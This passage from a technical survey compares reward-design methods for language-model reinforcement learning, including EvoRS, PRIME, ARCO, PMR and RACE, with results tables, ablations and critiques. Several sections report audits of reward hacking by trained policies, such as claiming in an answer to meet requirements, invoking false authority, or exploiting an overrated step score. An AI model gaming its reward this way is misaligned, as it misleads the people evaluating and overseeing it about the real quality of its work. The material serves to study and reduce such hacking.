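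Replay is a good way to find side effects like these, but the recorded answers have no human labels, so replay can't confirm that a repair was right. In one accepted revision at step 25, the standard deviation of the scores rose from 0.067 to 0.073, which shows only that the new criteria separated the answers slightly more.

### Results on writing and roleplay

The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B for 120 steps on either 944 writing tasks or 5,000 roleplay scenarios. Two comparison systems used fixed rubrics, one with a single rubric for the whole task and the other with a rubric for each question. Two more used dynamic rubrics, one following DR Tulu's method and the other generating new criteria for each pair of answers. All used the same judge during training. Three models outside the loop (GPT-5.6-Terra, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2) graded the trained policies, and the quality columns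 give their average. The other columns show how often an auditing model found reward hacking or a serious omission, such as an unfinished template or a contradiction of the scene. For roleplay, the hacking rate is per turn.

| Reward system | Writing quality | Hacking (%) | Omissions (%) | Roleplay quality | Hacking (%) | Omissions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9 | 7.7 | 27.8 | 60.9 | 6.1 | 13.0 |
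| Fixed rubric for the task | 56.3 | 13.8 | 21.8 | 59.9 | 7.4 | 16.0 |
| Fixed rubric for each question | 56.5 | 14.7 | 29.5 | 60.0 | 8.5 | 22.0 |
| DR Tulu's evolving rubrics | 56.2 | 11.0 | 23.9 | 59.6 | 9.6 | 18.0 |
| Criteria for each pair of answers | 56.4 | 10.1 | 31.1 | 58.6 | 8.8 | 15.5 |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5 | 19.9 | 65.7 | 5.3 | 10.0 |

All three judges ranked EvoRS first on both tasks, but the writing result is weak. EvoRS beat the fixed per-question rubrics by 0.45 points, with 502 wins, 463 losses and 29 ties. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. GPT-5.6-Terra scored EvoRS only 0.2 points above the untrained model, while the other two judges scored it about 3 points above.

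The roleplay results are much clearer. EvoRS scored 4.8 points higher than the untrained model and won 139 of 194 comparisons with it. It scored 5.7 points higher than the fixed per-question rubrics and won 145 comparisons. In the appendix, Li and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by resampling the test cases 20,000 times, and report that the intervals for both roleplay gains stay above zero. They don't report this for writing. Resampling test cases doesn't show how much the results would vary if the researchers trained the policies again.

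Counts of repeated text, which don't rely on a judge, also support the roleplay result. Repeated sentences made up 7.0% of the untrained model's dialogues, 15.8% after training with fixed per-question rubrics, 23.1% with DR Tulu's method and 1.1% with EvoRS.

The roleplay benchmark may suit EvoRS because it starts from full marks and deducts points for flaws. EvoRS can add deductions to its training reward, whereas the fixed baselines only average marks. EvoRS's advantage is small on the writing benchmark, which averages marks on criteria.

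The gain also shrank with a larger policy. Qwen3-8B improved by 1.8 points on roleplay, or by 1.1 when trained with a different judge. With the original judge, its storylines became more consistent and its characters more faithful to their descriptions, but its scores for human-likeness and storyline quality fell by 2.9 and 1.8 points. When the baselines show a similarly uneven pattern, the paper treats it as a sign of over-optimization.

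The researchers fixed the audit categories before comparing the methods and did not give them to the agent. For writing, the hacking categories were false authority, statements in the answer that it meets the requirements, and excessive attention to one visible feature. But the advice available to the agent in writing runs lists false authority, the same kind of statement about meeting requirements, and "dimension coupling" as the only forms of hacking to act on. If the agent worked these out from the rollouts, the match suggests that the categories were sensible. If the researchers supplied them, the audit was not really hidden from the agent. In both cases, a low rate of hacking in these categories doesn't rule out that other forms took their place.

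### More spread did not mean better roleplay

On roleplay, the variance in reward among answers to the same question was 0.0063 for EvoRS and 0.0137 for one of the dynamic-rubric baselines. That baseline's reward separated the answers more, but the policy trained with it ended up worse than before training. The fixed per-question rubrics had almost the same variance as EvoRS (0.0061) but scored 5.7 points lower.

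*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) helps explain this. It proves that a reward with very low variance makes learning slow, but notes that variance is not tied to accuracy. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels much of the benefit of higher variance.

To check whether the rewards put the answers in the right order, Li and colleagues had three models rank answers to writing tasks from 480 groups without seeing the rewards. At most checkpoints, EvoRS's rewards agreed with the combined ranking more often than the other systems' rewards did. One of the three models was GPT-5.4, which also designs the reward system, so this test is less independent than the final grading. The three models agreed with each other on 84% of pairs, and their combined ranking agreed with a human ranking on 71% of pairs in a sample of 20 groups.

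### What the ablations show

| Version of EvoRS | Writing | Change | Roleplay | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 57.00 | – | 65.68 | – |
| Can change criteria only | 56.59 | −0.41 | 61.16 | −4.52 |
| Uses the final reward system from the start | 56.31 | −0.69 | 60.57 | −5.10 |
| No selection among proposals | 56.96 | −0.04 | 62.49 | −3.18 |
| Can't reject an update | 56.81 | −0.19 | 63.91 | −1.77 |
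| No memory | 56.92 | −0.08 | 62.41 | −3.26 |

Most of EvoRS's advantage over the dynamic baselines appears only when the agent can change how the system scores answers and combines the marks, as well as the criteria. The criteria-only version keeps the same revision process, in which GPT-5.4 diagnoses problems, but scores just 1.5 points more on roleplay than DR Tulu's method. The dynamic baselines update their rubrics with the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B, but this difference in models alone doesn't explain most of the advantage.

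More surprisingly, EvoRS's final reward system, the product of dozens of proposals and tests, was hardly better than its first when each was used for a whole run. The first was the same fixed task rubric used in one of the baselines. Scores with the final system were 0.03 points higher on writing and 0.67 higher on roleplay.

Li and colleagues conclude that even a comprehensive reward system must keep changing during training. The result fits that conclusion, but the experiment tested only one fixed system, which was shaped by the faults of a policy late in training and so may have been a poor match for the untrained model. A reward system from the middle of the run might have done better.

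Another possible explanation for EvoRS's benefit is that any changing reward is harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each training step, which takes one extra line of code and no agent. Comparing EvoRS with random changes like these would show how much of the benefit comes from diagnosing the right problem.

The full system did less well in the audits. On writing, its hacking rate was 6.5%, slightly higher than with the criteria-only version (6.0%) or the final reward system used throughout (5.4%). On roleplay, it had the lowest hacking rate of the versions tested, but the criteria-only version had fewer serious omissions (8.5% against 10.0%).

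### The agent's memory

After each revision, EvoRS records the failure, the proposed changes, the replay results and whether the loop accepted a change. It condenses these records into advice for later revisions. This memory affects which reward systems the agent proposes next, though it never scores an answer. It is therefore a separate retained component, and it can change even when the reward graph doesn't. Two runs with the same policy and reward graph could receive different rewards ten steps later because their memories contain different failures.

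Memory helped considerably on roleplay, where removing it lowered performance by 3.26 points. But it can also preserve a decision after the reasons for it no longer apply. Suppose the agent proposes a stricter penalty for padding early on, when few answers are padded, and replay rejects it. The procedure requires the agent to drop ideas that conflict with recent rejections, so if padding spreads later, the record of that rejection could delay a penalty that has become useful. The advice reduces this risk by letting the agent retry a failed idea if it has new evidence.

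### Slow changes that replay could miss

Replay compares each proposal only with the current system, and only on recent answers, so performance can decline gradually. A proposal can pass if it worsens one measure by less than 0.05 and helps elsewhere. For example, five accepted revisions that each worsened the same measure by 0.04 would worsen it by 0.20 in total.

Medical regulators face a similar problem when a manufacturer keeps updating diagnostic software. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulates an approval rule that compares each update only with the latest approved version. Performance deteriorated gradually over successive updates, which is called bio-creep. Rules that compared each update with all earlier approved versions controlled this decline. In EvoRS, however, an earlier reward system may be the one the policy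 learned to exploit, so agreement with it isn't necessarily good. A similar check in EvoRS would need saved answers whose quality somebody had judged separately.

Using only recent answers creates a different gap, similar to the one left by DR Tulu's deletion rule. Once the policy stops leaving template text in its essays, a revision that weakens the penalty for it could go undetected. Replay is also poor at detecting a habit that has already spread to every answer. The published runs lasted 120 steps, enough for about 24 revisions, so a slow decline had little time to appear. DR Tulu's final run was more than 30 times as long.

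## Step-by-step credit learned during training: ARCO and PRIME

EvoRS revises how rewards are calculated, but each answer still gets a single reward, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every token. This is a crude signal for long tasks. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such an agent fails because of one bad tool call at turn 3, dozens of sensible later actions get the same penalty as the mistake.

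Averaging over many attempts helps, because useful steps tend to turn up more often in successes. But Zhang proves that even unlimited records may not show whether a step helped. Suppose an agent searches the web in half of its attempts and a library catalogue in the other half, and always succeeds. Perhaps the web would have worked every time, while the catalogue would have failed wherever the agent chose the web, which makes the web the better choice. If the two were swapped, the catalogue would be better, but the records would look the same. One way to find out is to return to the same situation and try the other action.

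A process reward model scores each step of a solution, but training one usually requires a label for each step. Developers can produce these labels by having a model finish the solution several times from each step and counting how often it succeeds. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* that ten steps with eight continuations each require 80 extra solutions per question. Repeating this whenever the policy changes would take a great deal of compute. PRIME and ARCO avoid this by learning step scores from final outcomes, which the training loop already collects.

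### PRIME's reward for each token

PRIME trains models on mathematics and programming. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, took its reward from the 2024 paper. The evaluator is a language model that starts as a copy of the policy, and a second, frozen copy serves as a reference. The evaluator's score for a whole answer is:

answer score = β × ln(evaluator's probability of the answer / reference's probability of the answer)

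Here β is a scaling constant, set to 0.05. A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each token, given the tokens before it. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, with one term per token:

token reward = β × ln(evaluator's probability of the token / reference's probability of the token)

If the evaluator gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.3, the reward is 0.05 × ln(0.6/0.3), or about 0.035. If the evaluator gives it 0.1 instead, the reward is about −0.055.

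*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* shows what these terms mean. If the reference model finished a partial answer in every possible way, the average ratio of the evaluator's probability to the reference model's across the finished answers would equal the ratio for the partial answer, because the evaluator's probabilities for all the continuations add up to 1. The running total of token rewards is therefore a kind of average of the scores that the finished answers would get, weighted towards the highest. A token's reward is how much it changes that average.

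The proof holds for any evaluator, including a bad one. It guarantees that the token rewards are consistent with the evaluator's score for the whole answer, but not that the score is right. If the evaluator overrates an answer, the token rewards divide up the inflated score.

### Keeping the evaluator up to date

At the start of training, the evaluator and the reference are identical, so every token reward is zero. In each round, the policy writes four answers to each of 256 questions. A program checks the answers, and the loop drops questions that are too easy or too hard. The evaluator then learns to score right answers higher than wrong ones. By default, it scores each batch before learning from its outcomes.

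The policy's advantage for each token has two parts. The outcome part is the answer's outcome minus the average outcome of the other three. If only one of the four is right, this is 1 for the right answer and −0.33 for each wrong one. The learned part is the sum of the token rewards from that token to the end of the answer, after subtracting from each a baseline computed from the other answers. Nothing caps the learned part, so a wrong answer that the evaluator overrates could still get positive credit.

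Cui and colleagues compared PRIME with training on outcomes alone. After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0 on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks and outcome-only training averaged 36.9, both starting from 28.8. PRIME also reached the same training reward in 40% as many steps, which took roughly half the time because each step was about 28% longer. These figures use a leave-one-out method for calculating advantages. With GRPO, PRIME's gain over outcome-only training was smaller, from 36.1 to 37.8.

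To test the updates, PRIME trained a process reward model in advance on 500,000 additional answers, then used it in two runs. The model stayed fixed in one run and kept learning from the policy's answers in the other. PRIME measured accuracy as how often the model scored a right answer above a wrong one. The fixed model started with high accuracy and gradually got worse, while the updated one improved and produced a better policy. The results appear only as curves, but the comparison is cleaner than ECHO's because the frozen evaluator was good to begin with. An evaluator that started as a plain copy of the policy did best, perhaps because it learned only from the policy's own answers.

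This accuracy measure applies to whole answers. It shows that updates kept the evaluator accurate as the policy changed, but not that the token rewards identified the steps that mattered.

### ARCO's evaluator for agents

ARCO also learns step credit from outcomes, and it generates written reasons for the credit. In *ARCO*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions that require several facts, such as when the university where Sergei Tokarev taught was founded. At each step the agent either searches a small set of paragraphs or submits an answer. It gets a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise.

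The evaluator is a language model with an extra component that produces scores. For each action, it reads the question, the steps so far and the action, then writes three criteria. For a search, these might include targeting the right person and not repeating an earlier query. The scoring component gives three marks between −1 and 1, and their average is the step's score.

The policy and the evaluator first warm up on examples from two stronger models. GPT-4o-mini attempts the training questions, and the policy learns to imitate its successful attempts. GPT-5.4 reads each complete attempt and its outcome, then writes criteria and scores for every step, which the evaluator learns to reproduce. Tian and colleagues chose a weaker model to make the attempts because a near-perfect one would have left the evaluator with few mistakes to learn from. They also adjusted the step scores so that they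 add up to each attempt's outcome.

For the first few passes through the training questions, the policy learns from the outcome reward alone. The evaluator trains on the same rollouts during this phase, so it can catch up with the policy before its scores start to count. Its training loss is:

evaluator loss = (sum of step scores − outcome)² + wording penalty

The wording penalty grows as the evaluator's criteria move away from what the warmed-up version would write. Without it, the evaluator could reduce its loss by writing meaningless text that happens to produce convenient scores. The penalty doesn't check the scores themselves.

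Once the step scores take over, each action gets credit for its own score and for all later scores in the attempt:

credit to come = this step's score + all later scores

advantage = α × (credit to come − average credit to come at the same position)

The constant α sets the strength of the signal. The positions are first search, second search and so on, with a separate position for the final action. Comparing scores within the same position matters because they differ systematically between early searches and final answers.

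Adding up later scores also adds up their errors. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives this as the motivation for another method, PURE, because a policy can learn to exploit a step whose score is too high.

### What the sum fixes

Suppose a successful attempt has three searches and a final answer. Its four scores must add up to 1, but many different sets of scores would. The table assumes that α is 1 and that the only other attempt in the batch failed and has four steps, each scored 0.

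| Scores in the successful attempt | Credit to come | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.375, 0.25, 0.125 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 1, 0.5, −0.5, 0 | 1, 0, −0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0, −0.25, 0 |

All three sets of scores satisfy the constraint exactly, but they train the policy differently. Equal scores push it four times as hard towards the first search as towards the final answer, because the first search also gets credit for everything after it. Giving the whole score to the final answer pushes equally towards all four steps, as the outcome reward alone would. The scores in the bottom row discourage the third search even though the attempt succeeded, which is right if that search was useless but not if it found the crucial fact.

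The constraint fixes the total, and therefore the credit to come at the first step. In an attempt with four steps, it leaves the other three values undetermined, and more training data wouldn't necessarily determine them. The evaluator's input for scoring the final answer includes the whole attempt, so the final score can offset whatever the earlier scores were, within the limits of the scale. How the evaluator divides the credit depends heavily on what it learned from GPT-5.4 and on the network's own tendencies.

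Tian and colleagues compared random pairs of one successful and one failed attempt to see how often the successful one had the higher step score. It did 82% to 87% of the time for final answers, but only 58% to 65% of the time for searches, where chance is 50%. They attribute the difference to the constraint, which doesn't specify how to distribute credit across steps. Part of the difference is unavoidable, since a good first search can still lead to a wrong answer. But the scores are least informative about the early decisions, where step-by-step credit would be most useful.

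The same measurements suggest that the scores add up only loosely to the outcome on new questions. For Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, final answers scored 0.33 more on average in successful attempts than in failed ones, and searches scored 0.07 more. If both kinds of attempt use three searches, their totals differ by about 0.54, but they would differ by 1 if they matched the outcomes exactly. This matters more for ARCO than it would for PRIME, which always keeps the real outcome in the policy's advantage. ARCO drops the outcome after the early phase, so a failed attempt with a high total can receive positive credit.

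### How much ARCO improved the agents

The experiments used 2,000 training questions and 500 evaluation questions from each of three datasets. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for policies built on Qwen3-4B (Q) and Llama-3.2-3B (L). Every trained method started from the same policy warm-up.

| Method | HotpotQA, Q | HotpotQA, L | 2Wiki, Q | 2Wiki, L | MuSiQue, Q | MuSiQue, L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
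| Warm-up only | 35.4 | 28.0 | 60.8 | 51.0 | 23.2 | 12.6 |
| Search-R1 (outcome reward) | 39.4 | 34.6 | 63.4 | 58.2 | 24.8 | 18.8 |
| R1-Searcher (outcome reward) | 41.0 | 35.0 | 62.0 | 57.8 | 26.0 | 17.4 |
| RaR (fixed rubric per question) | 38.0 | 29.6 | 61.4 | 53.8 | 26.6 | 16.0 |
| DR Tulu's evolving rubrics | 32.2 | 28.8 | 61.0 | 50.0 | 24.4 | 14.6 |
| AgentPRM (fixed step scorer) | 38.6 | 29.4 | 62.0 | 49.6 | 25.8 | 16.6 |
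| ARCO | 42.8 | 36.4 | 65.2 | 59.6 | 27.4 | 21.6 |

ARCO came first in all six columns, but it led the best alternative by 0.8 to 2.8 points, which is 4 to 14 more correct answers on 500 questions. The researchers also chose each method's best checkpoint using the same questions they report results on. Outcome rewards alone account for most of the improvement over the warm-up. These questions have short answers that a program can check, so the rubric methods' weak results are little evidence of how useful those methods are for essays or reports.

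On HotpotQA with Qwen, the agent scored 41.0 with one criterion per step, 42.8 with three, 41.4 with five, 40.6 with seven and 42.4 with nine. These differences follow no clear pattern and are about as large as ARCO's lead, which suggests how noisy the scores are. An evaluator with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as one with 4 billion.

The ablations suggest that the criteria help. On HotpotQA, predicting scores without writing criteria lowered the result by 3.0 points for Qwen and 1.2 for Llama. Using the same three criteria for every step lowered it by 4.8 and 1.4, and hiding the earlier steps from the evaluator lowered it by 1.2 and 1.0.

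The written rubrics are also fairly specific. When GPT-4o-mini was shown only a rubric and four actions from the same attempt, it picked the action the rubric was written for 42% to 55% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. This tests only the rubric's text, and the scoring component could still produce scores that don't follow from it.

None of the ablations froze the evaluator after the warm-up, so they don't show how much updating it contributed. AgentPRM is fixed, but it also calculates its scores differently and writes no criteria, so comparing it with ARCO doesn't isolate the effect of updating. ARCO's evaluator had also learned from how GPT-5.4 divided credit, which the outcome-only methods never used.

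### Credit that a rubric can raise but not reverse

*Personalized Memory Rubrics* (PMR; Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the learned evaluator much less power. It trains an agent that reads a long conversation history in pieces, updates a written summary of the user after each piece, and then answers a question from the summary. Only the answer earns a reward. If the answer is wrong, the agent may have missed a preference early on or overwritten it much later.

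In each of eight rounds, a language model compares successful and failed attempts and revises a rubric for good summaries. Some criteria apply to all users and others to a particular user. For a user whose preferences change often, one criterion might be that anything older than two conversations is out of date.

A frozen copy of the starting policy then reads the rubric and assigns a probability to each token in the summaries that the current policy wrote. If this probability is higher than the current policy's own, the token can receive extra credit:

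new advantage = advantage × (1 + 0.5 × surprise weight × boost)

The boost lies between 0 and 0.28, and the surprise weight between 0 and 1. The weight is low for predictable tokens, such as those copied from the previous summary. If the frozen copy gives a token a probability of 0.55 and the current policy gives it 0.50, the boost is (0.55 / 0.50)² − 1 = 0.21. With a surprise weight of 0.8, an advantage of 1 becomes 1.084. No token's advantage can increase by more than 14%, and tokens in failed attempts keep their ordinary GRPO advantage.

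The comparison doesn't isolate the rubric's effect, because the frozen copy differs from the current policy in two ways. It is given the rubric, and it has not been updated since training began. Comparing the frozen copy's probabilities with and without the rubric would separate the two effects.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model the policy started from, writes PMR's rubric from the policy's own attempts. Han and colleagues argue that this isn't circular, because the correctness of the answer decides whether credit is positive or negative and the rubric changes only its size. This is true for a single attempt, since no rubric can turn a failure into a success.

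Across many attempts, however, changing the size of the credit can reverse what the policy learns. Suppose a habit, such as starting every summary with the user's job, appears in 49 of 100 successes and 51 of 100 failures. If each success has an advantage of 1 and each failure −1, the habit's total credit is 49 − 51 = −2, and training slightly discourages it. If the rubric rewards the habit by adding 10% to its credit in successes, the total becomes 53.9 − 51 = +2.9, and training encourages it. The next rubric then comes from attempts in which the habit is more common. The limit on each change slows this feedback but doesn't remove it.

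PMR has one check against such rubrics. It measures whether successful attempts receive more endorsement than failed ones, and returns to ordinary GRPO for the round if the correlation is too weak. Unlike DR Tulu's retention rule, this ties the rubric to real outcomes. A rubric with a useless criterion could still pass if most of its criteria are sound.

The reported gains are large for such a small adjustment. On the 32,000-token version of PersonaMem, the benchmark that supplied the training questions, PMR scored 76.8%, compared with 67.5% for the best competing system. When the rubric did not affect credit, PMR scored 62.2%. A version that froze the rubric after first writing it levelled off well below the full system. On benchmarks from other sources, PMR's lead over the best competitor ranged from less than 0.1 to about 4 points.

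The ablations also show that a rubric can lower accuracy without reversing the sign of any credit. When criteria discovered for one user were kept out of the shared rubric, accuracy fell to 54.1%, about 8 points lower than with no rubric effect.

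## Deciding which examples train which component: RACE

ARCO and PRIME divide credit among the parts of an answer, while RACE assigns each group of answers to train either the policy or the rubric writer. Chen and colleagues built RACE on EvoLM's setup, in which one model fills both roles and the judge is frozen, but dropped the fixed 50-step phases. Instead, the rewards determine which role each group trains and when the roles switch.

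### The test for informative rewards

The policy writes eight answers to a question, and the judge scores them all under one rubric. RACE then calculates the standard deviation of the rewards and their tie rate:

tie rate = pairs of answers with almost equal rewards / all pairs

Eight answers make 28 pairs. At the start of training, RACE treats a group's rewards as uninformative if their standard deviation is 0.03 or less, or if their tie rate is 0.70 or more. It uses all other groups to update the policy through GRPO.

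To tell whether the cause is a weak rubric or a lack of variety, RACE measures how much the answers vary in wording and, using a frozen model, in meaning. If they vary little on both measures, it drops the group. Otherwise it counts the group as a rubric failure, keeps it out of the policy update, and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a training pair for the rubric generator.

Here are three invented groups, each with eight differently worded answers:

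| Rewards | Standard deviation | Tie rate | What the group trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.04 | The policy |
| All 0.95 | 0 | 1 | The rubric generator |
| All 0.10 | 0 | 1 | The rubric generator |

RACE routes groups with uniformly high scores and groups with uniformly low scores the same way, although they may have different problems. A stricter rubric might separate answers that all score 0.95. Answers that all score 0.10 may be bad because the question is too hard, in which case a new rubric helps only if some of them deserve partial credit.

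The tie rule can also remove a group with a clear signal. If one answer scores 0.9 and the other seven score 0.2, then 21 of the 28 pairs tie, a tie rate of 0.75. At the starting threshold, this group doesn't train the policy, although GRPO would have given the good answer an advantage of 2.65.

The test for varied wording can miss identical answers. It measures the share of three-token sequences that are distinct, and the published cut-off for low variety is 0.05. But eight copies of an answer can have a share as high as 0.125, because each sequence appears at least eight times. RACE would therefore drop the copies only if the answer itself was very repetitive. Otherwise it would train the generator to separate identical answers.

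### What triggers a change of phase

RACE switches from a policy phase to a rubric phase when the running average of the share of saturated groups in each batch of 64 questions reaches 40%. A group is saturated when its average reward is high and its standard deviation is 0.06 or less. The uniformly high group in the table therefore counts towards the switch and the uniformly low one doesn't, although each supplies a training pair.

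In the rubric phase, the generator writes eight candidate rubrics for each stored question, and the judge scores the stored pair under each of them:

rubric reward = new gap / old gap, limited to the range −1 to 1

The gap is the score of the answer that did better under the old rubric minus the score of the other answer. A gap below 0.05 under the old rubric counts as 0.05. The phase ends when the average reward over five steps is no more than 0.005 above the average over the previous five.

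So which answer counts as better depends on the rubric that has just failed. If that rubric scored two essays 0.96 and 0.94, a new rubric that scores them 0.80 and 0.75 gets the full reward of 1. A new rubric that reverses their order gets −1, even if the second essay is better. After an exact tie, an arbitrary rule picks the better answer. Chen and colleagues found gaps below 0.025 in only 5% of the pairs they examined, which is surprisingly few because that 5% includes every exact tie. EvoLM's assumption that newer answers are better may also be wrong, but it doesn't come from the old rubric.

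RACE adjusts its thresholds during training to keep policy phases to about 25 steps and rubric phases to about 12. If policy phases run longer, it lowers the saturation level that ends them, so the timing of the switches depends partly on these target lengths. In the published run, policy phases averaged 27.0 steps in the first half of training and 21.4 in the second.

RACE also has a target of excluding 20% of groups from the policy update, but this looks unreachable. Exact ties fail the test at any threshold, and they made up 24.5% of the 32,653 groups that Chen and colleagues examined. RACE would therefore keep loosening the test, and at the published settings the threshold for the standard deviation would fall to zero well before the end of the 500 policy updates.

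### When equal rewards are correct

RACE has no category for different answers that deserve the same score. Suppose all eight answers solve an equation correctly, some by factoring and some with the quadratic formula. A good rubric gives them equal marks. RACE is right to keep them out of the policy update, but it then rewards the generator for criteria that separate correct solutions, such as one that asks for factoring. The next policy phase could train the policy to prefer factoring for no good reason.

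Such cases may be common. In 95.5% of the exactly tied groups, every answer scored at least 0.8. Chen and colleagues attribute this to rubrics that have become too easy for the policy, but correct answers to easy questions would produce the same pattern. For questions with an answer key, checking the tied answers against it could help distinguish the two explanations. For essays, people would have to compare a sample of the tied answers.

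### RACE against EvoLM

The policy average below covers eight benchmarks of mathematics, programming, reasoning and knowledge, and RewardBench-2 again tests the evaluator.

| Source of reward | RewardBench-2 | Policy average |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, a scalar reward model | 86.4 | 63.5 |
| RLCER, one model trained to reason and write rubrics at once | 45.0 | 68.6 |
| Rubrics from untrained Qwen3-8B | 26.2 | 70.1 |
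| Rubric-ARM, a generator and judge trained on preference labels | 56.1 | 70.8 |
| Rubrics from GPT-4.1 | 36.6 | 71.0 |
| EvoLM | 46.0 | 71.3 |
| RACE | 49.2 | 73.0 |

RACE beat EvoLM on all eight benchmarks and used 200 rubric updates, compared with EvoLM's 500. More than half of its lead comes from two benchmarks, BBH (reasoning puzzles, 4.7 points) and PopQA (factual questions, 3.3 points). All eight have answers that a program can check, so the comparison gives little evidence about essays or advice. Chen and colleagues ran RACE three times but took the baseline results from earlier reports, and they give no error bars.

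RACE also seems to have stopped exact ties from becoming more common. They made up 22.4% of groups after 500 policy updates, compared with 44% in the fixed-alternation run, though the two figures were measured on different questions. The rewards still became more similar during training, with their average standard deviation falling from 0.073 to 0.064.

The ablations remove or replace one part at a time:

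| Version of RACE | RewardBench-2 | Policy average |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 49.2 | 73.0 |
| Every group updates the policy | 48.7 | 70.8 |
| Generator trains on uniformly sampled data | 47.9 | 71.4 |
| Only a filter for tied groups | 45.1 | 70.9 |
| Random phase lengths | 45.3 | 71.4 |
| Fixed 50-step phases | 44.3 | 71.3 |
| Thresholds stay at their starting values | 47.1 | 72.1 |

The generator learned more from the stored failures than from uniformly sampled data, so the stored pairs seem useful on average, even if some come from equally good answers.

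Oddly, though, most of these changes bring the policy back to about EvoLM's level, and so does changing RACE's targets. The average fell to 71.4 both with shorter phases and when RACE aimed to keep out 10% of groups instead of 20%. Perhaps the parts work only in combination and at the right settings, or perhaps 73.0 is partly the result of a lucky choice of settings.

The ablation with fixed phases also changes more than the trigger, because its phases last 50 steps, about twice as long as RACE's usual policy phases and four times as long as RACE's usual rubric phases. A run with fixed phases of 25 steps for the policy and 12 for the rubric would show whether switching in response to the rewards helps, or whether shorter phases and fewer rubric updates are enough.

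### Fixed rules and moving thresholds

RACE's thresholds carry over from one step to the next, so each adjustment is a retained update. But the allocation of training data can also shift when the rule that sets it is fixed. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule in a system called SRPO.

SRPO sends correct answers to GRPO, along with wrong answers to questions that no attempt got right. A wrong answer goes to self-distillation if another attempt at the same question succeeded. The model recomputes the token probabilities for its wrong answer with the successful one in its prompt, and training moves the policy's original probabilities towards them. As the policy improves, fewer answers are wrong, so more of the training comes from GRPO.

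Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) measured this shift with a similar rule. Their model matches a batch of cells to a list of cell types, given the most active genes in each cell. If every attempt fails, the model can learn from a worked solution by OpenAI's o1. Over five passes through the data with Qwen3-8B, the share of attempts that were correct and therefore went to GRPO rose from 50.4% to 74.4%. The share for which the model learned from a different, successful attempt fell from 26.8% to 13.1%.

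In SRPO's own tests on science questions and tool use, SRPO brought Qwen3-8B to an average of 77.4% within ten hours of training, compared with 74.0% for GRPO and 71.1% for self-distillation alone. Assigning each answer to one of the two signals also worked better in the long run than mixing both for every answer (75.6% against 72.3%, both without SRPO's extra weighting of confident predictions). Li and colleagues argue that self-distillation on a correct answer pushes the model towards another correct answer for no reason. When they applied it only to correct answers, performance got worse and training became unstable. There is a similar risk in training RACE's generator to separate equally good answers.

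SRPO did much worse in another group's experiments. In *Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it against their own method on six mathematics benchmarks. With Qwen3-8B it averaged 39.7%, compared with 46.5% for GRPO, and it also scored below GRPO with two smaller models. In their setup, the model acting as teacher saw a reference solution rather than one of its own successful attempts. They argue that a model that can see the solution stops considering alternatives, and that the policy then learns to be just as certain without having seen it. A routing rule can therefore choose suitable answers for self-distillation and still do harm if self-distillation teaches the wrong thing.

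Zhang and colleagues' own method decides token by token whether to pull the policy towards the helped model or push it away. It pulls where the policy is fairly certain and pushes where the policy is uncertain. The method recalculates the cut-off for every answer, so unlike RACE's thresholds, the cut-off carries nothing over from earlier answers.

### A trained router

A router can also be a trained model. *SWE-Ladder* (2026) compares a trained router with hand-written rules in a system that trains an agent to fix software bugs. The router labels each of the agent's steps as finding the faulty code, reproducing the failure or writing the fix. Training covers these stages in turn. In each stage, a frozen copy of the starting model receives the relevant part of a known repair, such as the names of the changed files, and guides the agent on the steps with that label.

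The hand-written rules label each step using the agent's tool calls. For example, editing a source file changes the label to "writing the fix". Most other steps keep the previous label, though three searches in a row during reproduction change it back to "finding the fault". The alternative, which the paper calls a neural router, is a linear classifier trained on 8,179 steps that a language model, Qwen3.8-Max, had labelled. It labels each step from the frequencies of words and word pairs, without using earlier steps.

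On 2,261 other steps, the classifier agreed with Qwen3.8-Max 98.6% of the time and the rules 92.0%, though the classifier had an advantage because it had trained on labels from that model. Yet the agent trained with the rules solved more of the test problems, reaching 16.4%, up from 9.6% before training. The paper suggests that the classifier's labels jump between stages, while the rules keep neighbouring steps together. Each router had only one training run, but the result resembles those of the EvoLM and RACE experiments, where the evaluator with the highest score on a fixed test trained the worst policy.

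None of these systems trains a router alongside the policy, so their results don't show how well a router that keeps learning would work. Such a router would get feedback only on the routes it chose. If it wrongly sent one kind of question to the rubric generator, it would get no feedback on what the policy could have learned from those questions unless it sometimes sent them to the policy instead.

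## Evaluators replaced only after a test on fixed labels: the Red Queen Gödel Machine

The Red Queen Gödel Machine (RQGM) searches over the code around a fixed language model, such as the prompts, tools and parsing rules that turn the model into a paper writer or reviewer. It doesn't train any model weights, but its evaluator still changes during the search, so it faces the same problem as the training loops. Its rule for accepting a new evaluator is stricter than EvoRS's because it compares evaluators on examples with known verdicts rather than on the unlabelled recorded answers that EvoRS uses.

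Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) introduced the system in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, a June preprint that they revised in October. "Red Queen" refers to the hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting just to survive among other evolving species (University of Cambridge, *The Red Queen hypothesis*, 2026).

### Self-improvement with a fixed evaluator

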